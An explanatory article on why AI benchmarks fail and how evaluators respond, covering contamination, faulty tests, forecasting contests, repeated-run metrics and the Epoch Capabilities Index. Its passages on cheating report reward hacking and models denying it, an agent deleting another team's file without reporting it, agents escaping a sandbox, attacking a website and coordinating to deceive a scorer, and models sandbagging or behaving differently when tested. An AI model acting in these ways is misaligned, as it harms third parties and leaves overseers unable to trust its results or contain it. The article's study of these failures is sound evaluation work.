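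To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). GPT-5 had the task, the official fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. One AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and in the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details for some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores.

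Faulty tests can also pass poor solutions. In March 2026 METR reported that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The benchmark failed some good solutions too, but the two kinds of error do not usefully cancel out, because they occur on different tasks and affect models differently.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra notes that the top score on that part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through memorization, luck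 or tests that accepted wrong answers.

Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that includes the faults reviewers found, the hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI published its overall finding about SWE-bench Pro but not which tasks it judged broken, so others cannot easily recalculate the scores. An audit trail seems a modest request, since the reviewers have already done most of the work.

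### New questions on a schedule

LiveBench started in 2024 and draws its questions from recent publications and competitions. It uses only questions with a definite answer, so software can grade them. The original plan was to add questions every month and replace the whole benchmark about every six months. LiveCodeBench adds coding problems as contest websites publish them and records each problem's release date, so readers can pick out problems published after a given model's training cutoff.

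New questions sometimes closely resemble old ones, since contest setters reuse ideas and journalists cover similar events. The LiveBench paper first described the benchmark as "contamination-free" and later changed this to "contamination-limited". Replacing questions on a schedule also does little about saturation. Models that have mastered a type of question will master next month's versions too, unless the new ones are harder.

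The schedule doesn't guarantee that updates will continue. HELM was also presented as a living benchmark, but it no longer receives new results. Before relying on any benchmark of this kind, readers can check the date of its newest tasks to see whether it is still being updated.

### Tasks from new software

SWE-rebench, from the cloud computing company Nebius, and SWE-bench-Live, from a team led by Microsoft researchers, automate the way SWE-bench was built. Both appeared in 2025 with plans for roughly monthly updates. Their software searches the code-sharing site GitHub for recently fixed bugs and reconstructs each program as it was before the fix. It then runs the project's tests and keeps the bug as a task if the tests fail on the old version and pass on the fixed one.

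This produces far more tasks than people could write by hand. SWE-rebench began with more than 21,000. The tasks' weakness is their quality, because the check confirms only that the official fix passes the tests. It would miss both main faults in SWE-bench Verified, since the official fix always uses the function names the tests expect and fixes every bug they cover. Even though three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, at least 82 of the 500 were faulty. An automated pipeline probably leaves a larger share of faulty tasks unless people review its output, and reviewing a new batch every month is expensive.

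### Tasks generated during the test

A computer program can also generate new tasks each time the test runs. In 2024, researchers at Apple released GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Most of the models they tested scored lower when only the numbers changed, although the reasoning required was the same. A program could generate the mazes in Burden's account of evaluation in the same way, and could also make them larger as models improve.

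When tasks are generated from templates as the test begins, no model can have memorised them. But the method works only where a program can calculate the right answer, which excludes most professional work. Developers can also generate millions of practice tasks from the same templates. A model trained on them would still have to solve each new task, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles other kinds of problems.

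### Secret tasks

Evaluators who use a held-out set write the tasks privately and publish only the scores. They can reuse the tasks until the answers leak or the models master them, so this method suits tasks that are expensive to write. OpenAI concluded from the failure of SWE-bench Verified that the field needs more privately written benchmarks. It cited its own GDPval as an example, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers.

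In the study of 60 benchmarks, hiding test data did not noticeably delay saturation, so the main benefit of hiding it is that people can trust the scores more. That trust depends on who has seen the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, and in January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Even without such an arrangement, evaluators who test a commercial model usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers and rely on its promise not to train on the questions.

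Secrecy also hides a benchmark's mistakes from outsiders. Only its owners can find out that a task is impossible, and they may have little reason to check.

### Forecasts

Nobody can leak the answer to a question about next month's events. The forecasting website Metaculus uses such questions in FutureEval, a series of tournaments that compares AI systems with professional human forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Most of the bots came from outside developers, who competed for $50,000. A bot typically searches the news, passes what it finds to one or more language models and submits a probability.

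Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. Metaculus then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, which is a good precaution because choosing them by the shared questions would have favored bots that were merely lucky on those questions.

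In the team scores below, zero means the two teams were equally accurate and a negative number means the professionals did better. The figures for the first four rounds come from Metaculus, those for the fifth from its spring report, and those for the last from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Round | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
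| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significantly different from zero (p = 0.935) |

The bots made no clear progress against the professionals during the first four rounds but had nearly caught up by the fifth. The table has no comparison for the second half of 2025, so it doesn't show whether they improved steadily or suddenly. The last two results also don't prove that the teams are equal, because with about 100 questions a season, a real difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

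Individual results still favour people, but less than they did. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Wilson also reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie depends on combining only the best ones.

FutureEval separates improvements in models from improvements in the software around them. Metaculus runs its own bots on many different models, all with nearly the same prompt since 2024, so differences between the bots mostly reflect the models. In spring 2026, none of these bots reached the top ten and only one made the top 20, whereas at least one had reached the top ten in each earlier tournament for which Metaculus lists results. Outside developers had got better results from the available models by improving the research and combining forecasts. The fixed prompt keeps the comparison between models fair, but the bots'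 results increasingly understate what the models can do.

Forecasting tests have their own weaknesses. Evaluators wait weeks or months for the answers, luck has a large effect on the scores, and a system may do well by copying. ForecastBench, a separate test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Entrants receive the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had scored worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. A bot that repeated the price would therefore have outperformed most of them without any forecasting skill.

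Human baselines also go out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical extrapolation that it says becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026. FutureEval's comparison is more trustworthy in this respect because the professionals answer the same questions as the bots every season.

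ForecastBench was updating its leaderboard every night in August 2026, and Metaculus published its summer results on 1 December 2026. Metaculus also keeps a leaderboard that continuously compares models with professionals between tournaments.

### Open mathematical problems

Research mathematics is another source of questions without published answers. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already solved the questions, but they published their answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week later. During that week anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and no system could have found the official answers online.

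Epoch AI's FrontierMath now includes a set of open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI chose problems with solutions that a computer can check. First Proof asked for full proofs, which experts had to read, and that limits how many attempts anyone can grade. But requiring automatic checking excludes much of mathematics, where the result is an argument rather than a number or an object that a program can test.

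Each of these problems can be used as a test only once, because later models may train on the published solution. Testing the next generation of models therefore requires different problems, and nobody knows in advance how hard those are. If models solve three of ten problems this year and five of another ten next year, they may have improved, or the second set may have been easier.

### Can AI write the tests?

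If AI could design good evaluations, the supply of tests might grow along with the abilities they measure. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. Because this finding passed through two news outlets and depends heavily on what METR counted as useful, it is better evidence that the designs were generally weak than that every one was worthless.

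A poor result would not be surprising. Developers have improved models fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and the model can learn from millions of attempts. There is no such check for whether an evaluation is good, and people may discover its faults only after it has been widely used, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

AI already helps with narrower parts of the work. GPT-5 carried out OpenAI's search for contamination across 500 tasks and three models, which would have been very tedious for people to do. Models could also look for tests that require something the task description doesn't mention, and engineers could confirm what they find. This may be the more valuable use for now, because automated pipelines can already produce thousands of tasks but evaluators lack people to check them.

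Another reason to keep people involved in the design is that a model is unlikely to write a good test of something it does not understand. Its tests may therefore leave out the abilities that would distinguish a better model from itself.

### When the tasks change, scores stop being comparable

Replacing tasks by any of these methods makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, because the tasks differ. In tests run for the release of SWE-bench-Live, the same agent with the same model solved about 43% of SWE-bench Verified and about 19% of the new tasks. Contamination could explain some of this gap, but the new tasks also came from many more software projects and may have been harder or more often broken. The two scores are not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

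Scores can also stop being comparable when the tasks stay the same but the software around the model, called a scaffold, changes. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", that it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. It also uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its own systems. A score from before the upgrade is therefore not directly comparable with a later one, or with a developer's own figure for all 500.

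The simplest way to compare scores from different batches of tasks is to run old models on the new tasks. Suppose model A scores 60% on January's tasks and model B scores 60% on June's. If A then scores 50% on June's tasks, B is the better model by ten points. Running B on January's tasks is less reliable because B may have seen them in training. Statistical methods can extend these comparisons across many models and versions of a test, but the versions must still have some models or tasks in common. Companies withdraw old models, so evaluators should run them on each new batch of tasks while they still can.

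## From a new model to a published result

Testing a new model takes time even when evaluators already have good tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes testing a model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The computing should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

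### METR's procedure

METR first sets up access to the model. If the model is unreleased, METR's staff restrict who can use it and debug the unfamiliar ways it responds to their software. If it is an open model, which anyone can download and host, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps none of the data, because stored data could expose METR's private tasks.

METR then tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. For example, a model might know which command to run but write it in a format that the scaffold cannot read. The development tasks are separate from the test tasks because a scaffold tuned on the test tasks could suit them in particular, and the score would then overstate how well the model handles other work.

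The test consists of six independent runs on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In each run, the agent works through many steps until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Staff restart runs when the infrastructure breaks and repair any faulty tasks they find.

Next, the evaluators check whether the model had enough tokens, since a run that hit the limit might have succeeded with a higher one. They also look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the intended task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people flag more by hand. Several reviewers then decide which runs to rescore.

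METR publishes the result once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It does not promise to cover every model. In May 2026 it had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so a model's absence from METR's chart is not evidence that the model is weak.

### Where the extra days go

METR does not say how the one to two weeks divide between these steps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) give more detail in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* about what slows evaluators down. Their leaderboard, HAL, compares AI agents on benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. For the paper, they ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks. Spreading the runs over hundreds of virtual machines cut the running time from weeks to hours, but problems with software and suppliers remained.

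Some of these problems stopped the work. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting that many scaffolds relied on, so developers had to rewrite those scaffolds. A widely used software library recognised reasoning models by name, so it could not turn on GPT-5's reasoning until someone updated it. A bug in the logging software took months to fix.

Other problems were worse because the evaluations kept running. When agents sent requests faster than a company allowed, some failed silently and the scoring software recorded wrong answers. The hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so tests before and after the switch measured different models. OpenRouter, which passes requests to several hosts, could answer one request with a heavily compressed copy of a model and the next with a less compressed one.

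More computers would do little about any of this, because someone has to work out whether a failure came from the model, the task or the software, and then run part of the test again. Evaluators who skipped that work could publish within a day or two, but some of their scores would be wrong.

### Inspect and the Benchmarking Hub

Shared software saves evaluators from solving the same problems separately. Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, runs several agents at a time in isolated environments and records their steps for review in a viewer. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains tests contributed by others. Anyone with access to a new model can use Inspect to test it right away, without waiting for a leaderboard to add it.

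Epoch AI runs its Benchmarking Hub on Inspect. According to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), the Hub stores the prompt, the model's response and the score for every question. Internally, it also links each evaluation to the exact version of the code that ran it. At the relaunch in February 2025, the public could see only an approximate copy of that code, though Epoch AI planned to release the exact versions. Visitors must pass a bot check before reading the logs, which makes the questions less likely to end up in training data.

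Epoch AI expected to add many models on the day they were released. It can be much faster than METR partly because some of its tests, such as the science questions in GPQA, need only one answer per question, whereas METR's agents may take hundreds of actions. The Hub also covers older and smaller models, which helps people study trends.

### What HAL's logs revealed

People can't read thousands of transcripts, even with a good viewer. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour that researchers describe. They applied it to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks: AssistantBench (research on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the computations in published papers). When people checked samples of the flagged runs, they agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues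 did not measure how many cases Docent missed.

The table shows how often an agent misused or failed to operate a tool, and how often it met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

| Benchmark | Tool failure, in failed runs | Tool failure, in successful runs | Obstacle, in failed runs | Obstacle, in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 32.1% | 24.5% | 56.4% | 2.3% |
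| SciCode | 97.7% | 100% | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | 89.7% | 83.9% | 40.3% | 10.6% |

Tool failures are a poor explanation for failed tasks. Every successful run on SciCode had at least one, so agents must often recover from them. Obstacles in the environment look more serious because they were much more common in failed runs. On AssistantBench, however, this difference is partly due to the definition, since Docent flagged only runs that ended without a final answer. An agent that met a missing file might also have failed with the file present. To find out, the researchers would have had to restore each run to the moment before the obstacle, remove the obstacle and let the agent continue, which they could not afford. Some failures on these benchmarks are therefore caused by the test rather than the model, but nobody knows what share.

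The choice of scaffold also changed the results. Scaffolds built for a specific benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. An evaluator who used either scaffold for every model would have unintentionally favoured one company's. More reasoning left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

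Leaked answers made some scores too high. The official scaffold for TAU-bench, in which an agent plays an airline's customer service representative, showed the model some worked examples before each task. Kapoor and colleagues learned from the logs that these examples included tasks from the test. They had already run the scaffold with several models and had to throw out all those results. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the official answer online, in a copy of the benchmark or a research paper.

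An agent can also pass some benchmark tasks without doing anything. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks. Some customers in these tasks ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, and the scoring software mainly checks whether the final booking records are correct. An idle agent therefore gets the same mark on those tasks as one that understood the rules. If a real agent scores 60% and passed every task the idle agent did, it passed only 35% of the remaining tasks (22 out of every 62). Every agent benchmark should probably report the score of a do-nothing agent, which costs almost nothing to run.

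### One success, or success every time

Another weakness of HAL, which could not be fixed with its logs, was that most of its results came from a single run of each task. Kapoor and colleagues attributed this to the cost of repeated runs. By April 2026 the project had paused testing of new models to work on reliability.

Repeated runs make it possible to ask two different questions about a model: whether it can do a task at all, and whether it can do the task every time. Suppose a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Evaluators write the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates are:

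pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The same attempts can produce different scores depending on the metric. If a model succeeds in five of six attempts, its single-try score is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. All 15 contain at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five contain no failures, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

Whether to use pass@k or pass^k depends on the decision. Someone worried about hacking should look at pass@k, because an attacker whose first break-in attempt fails can often try again. An airline that plans to let an agent change bookings unsupervised should look at pass^k.

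An agent's success rate on a single run can be much higher than the share of tasks it solves every time. Hugging Face cites a TAU-bench result in which performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all of eight. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 1.7% of them (0.6⁸). The actual figure is much higher because the agent could solve some tasks almost every time. METR saw a similar pattern with GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

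### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 researchers at Google published a benchmark designed to measure consistency (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They wanted questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier group had got wrong, and wrote close variants of each with different names or a different layout. The final benchmark has 136 families of four questions, or 544 in total.

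Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The first five rows below show the top five models.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
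| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. Small differences in the first column become large ones in the second: Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right. (Claude Opus 5.5 also refused to answer a few questions. Counting its refusals and unfinished answers as correct would raise its strict score to 67.4%.)

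Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models fail these tasks mostly because they are inconsistent, and rarely because they lack the ability. They point out that the top models solved almost every family at least once, but this is easy to do because one correct answer to any of the four variants is enough. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, a 97.8% success rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It managed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed in all six attempts. It seems fairer to say that about half of the problem is inconsistency and the other half is specific things the models cannot do.

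Mistakes in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, made up 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with reading images than with text. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones.

The benchmark does not show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people tried the original question in each family with pen and paper, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The top models scored higher than that on a single try, even though the benchmark includes only questions that at least three of the four people solved. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 answers right in a row, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

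### Cheating

Consistent success is weak evidence of ability if the agent cheated each time. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, or 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. The lower figure is the safer measure of what the models demonstrated, but it may understate their ability, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out.

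Cheating is hard to detect. AISI defines it as going outside a task's scope or doing something the task's rules forbid. It uses a language model to read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions, and it checked this monitor against cases that people had identified. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested had cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Reviewers at NIST, the US standards agency, confirmed by hand each successful cheat they reported from past test records, but they also warn that their software may have missed others.

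Another approach, used in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), is to plant exploitable flaws in coding tasks so that software can detect whenever an agent uses one. This removes the need for a human or AI judge, but only for the planted flaws.

The broadest public source for comparing models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its test of reward hacking gives agents ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

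| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top few models may be due to chance, because each version of a scenario ran only five times and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios secret. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

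Evaluators can use these rates to decide which results to review most closely. If two models pass the same number of tasks but one cheats in half of its runs on other benchmarks, that model's passes need much closer review. Evaluators cannot use the rates to correct a model's score on another benchmark, because opportunities to cheat vary from test to test.

Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked the website Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Evaluators of such agents have to secure the test environment as well as the answers.

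A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently than in ordinary use, the result describes only its behaviour in tests. A model that detects a benchmark may search for the published answers and score too high, or deliberately underperform and score too low. Tests for cheating are especially vulnerable, because a model that cheats only when it seems to be unobserved would score very well. Realistic tasks reduce the problem, but evaluators can rarely be sure that a model has not detected the test.

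### Audit trails and shared records

Readers of a leaderboard usually see only a percentage. Ganhotra wants every score to have an audit trail that covers faulty tasks, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Companies would have to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" test, against 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no results for other companies' models and disclosed nothing about how it had built or checked the test.

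Ganhotra's list mostly concerns the benchmark. HAL's experience suggests that the trail should also cover the runs: which version of the model was tested and when, the scaffold and settings, the number of attempts, and which runs were restarted, excluded or rescored. The TAU-bench leak is the best argument for this. The faulty examples came with the benchmark's official software, and the problem was not visible in the accuracy figures alone. Kapoor and colleagues found the leak because they had kept the logs, which they have since published for others to search. METR provides part of such a record by publishing its analysis code, its data and a dated list of changes, which includes a March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake.

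Publishing complete logs would reveal secret tasks, but evaluators can document most of how they reached a result without them. They can publish the outcome of every run under an anonymous task number, along with the settings and the reasons for any rescoring.

Such records are more useful if other people's software can read them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods, created a common format called Every Eval Ever. Hugging Face describes three parts: a standard list of what to record about each evaluation, software that checks files against that standard, and converters for logs from popular tools, including Inspect and HELM. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results to a shared collection. A converter cannot supply details that the original evaluators never logged, so the format works best for people who plan to use it from the start.

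Run-level records let readers answer questions the original evaluators did not ask, without paying to repeat the runs. Two agents may both average 50% on a benchmark, one because it solves half of the tasks every time and the other because it solves each task half of the time. Over four attempts, the first succeeds every time on 50% of the tasks and the second on about 6%. Readers need the result of each run to calculate this difference, because both agents have the same average.

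## Putting results from changing tests on one scale

Suppose the best model of 2023 scored 50% on a test that has since become too easy, and the best model of 2026 scores 60% on the harder test that replaced it. The two percentages don't show how much AI improved, because neither model took the other's test. A third model that took both tests can link the two scores. Its score on the old test shows how far ahead of the 2023 model it is, and its score on the new test shows how far behind the 2026 model it is. Adding the two gaps gives the progress between 2023 and 2026.

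Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different exams in different years. One solution is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Epoch AI uses a version of it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Gringras and Salahshoor used to measure how outdated the models in research papers were.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

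The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the expected score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

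Steepness determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which has a steepness of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which has a steepness of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models close to its own difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does. But a model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so WeirdML stays useful for longer as models improve. Anyone who designs a benchmark faces this trade-off. A thousand questions of widely varying difficulty cover a broader range of capability than a thousand of equal difficulty, but measure it less precisely.

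A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce the known scores. The calculation uses no information about when a model came out, who made it or how much computing went into its training, so any rise in estimated capabilities over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption built into the method.

The scores alone don't determine the scale, though. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because each difference C − D stays the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness also leaves them unchanged. Fixing two values settles the scale, as Celsius does with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Zero is arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not twice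 as capable as one at 80.

### An example with three models

Take three invented models and two tests, both with a steepness of 0.1. Models A and C never took the same test.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested |
| B | 90% | 20% |
| C | Not tested | 60% |

Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score. On the old test, model A is at the test's difficulty, and model B is ln(9) / 0.1 = 22 points above it. On the new test, model B is ln(4) / 0.1 = 14 points below that test's difficulty, and model C is ln(1.5) / 0.1 = 4 points above it. Model C is therefore 18 points ahead of B and 40 ahead of A. If A is at 110, B is at 132 and C is at 150.

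The formula also predicts the scores for the empty cells. Model A would score about 3% on the new test, and model C about 98% on the old one. Evaluators can check such predictions by running one of the missing tests, if the old model is still available.

The example is easy to solve because it assumes the steepness of each test is already known. If it weren't, there would be five unknowns (three capabilities, two difficulties and two steepnesses, minus the two set by the fixed points) and only four scores. A real index needs much more overlap than this. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

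Overlap also helps less when the shared models score near 0% or 100%. In the data behind one of Epoch AI's charts, five models had taken both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder mock mathematics competition. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. At a steepness of 0.1, a rise from 1% to 2% moves a model's estimated capability by 7 points, while a rise from 50% to 51% moves it by 0.4. One lucky answer could therefore shift the link between the two tests considerably. The index has to connect them mainly through other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

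### Why a saturated test measures poorly

At a score of p, the slope of the curve is α × p(1 − p). Dividing the noise in a score by this slope gives the approximate uncertainty in capability:

uncertainty in C ≈ noise in the score / (α × p(1 − p))

When a model scores 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 95% it is 0.0475, which is 5.3 times smaller, so the same amount of noise in the score leaves 5.3 times as much uncertainty about the model's ability.

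In a calculation with Epoch AI's public code that assumes equal noise at both scores, a model that scored 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath would be at about 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, and one that scored 95% would be at about 176 ± 4. These figures imply a steepness of about 0.2 and noise of about 4 percentage points in the score.

Assuming equal noise is pessimistic, because a model that answers almost every question correctly can vary only a little from one run to the next. Epoch AI now assumes that noise is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it shrinks near both ends of the scale. Under that assumption, the ratio falls from 5.3 to its square root, 2.3, and the ± 4 would be closer to ± 1.7.

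Uncertainty falls only with the square root of the number of results. If the noise is equal, it would take about 28 independent results at 95% to locate a model as precisely as one result at 50%. On Epoch AI's assumption, it would take about five. This is a good reason to spend money on one harder benchmark instead of several on which the model scores close to 100%.

Both calculations assume that a perfect model would score 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and the formula will still assign it a specific capability even though the score only sets a lower limit. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest very hard benchmarks, because few models have done well enough on them to reveal the shape of the curve.

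### What the index shows about the pace of progress

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores that testing every model on every benchmark would have produced. Google DeepMind also funded the study.

They estimated that the best available models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Their scale differs from the ECI's, but they put the models that later became Epoch AI's fixed points 0.84 units apart, so 0.55 units is roughly 13 ECI points. A gain of 0.55 units is also about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which came out less than six months apart. But GPT-4.5 was already behind other models when it came out, so this comparison makes progress look faster than it was.

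Ho and colleagues also tested how soon the method would detect faster progress. They generated artificial scores in which the rate of improvement suddenly doubled. They then fitted two straight lines to the estimated capabilities and counted an acceleration whenever the second line was steep enough compared with the first. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. The amount of noise mattered more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

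This speed comes with many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. If progress really did double in 20 of 100 periods and the method caught every case, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to decide what to investigate further, which seems right.

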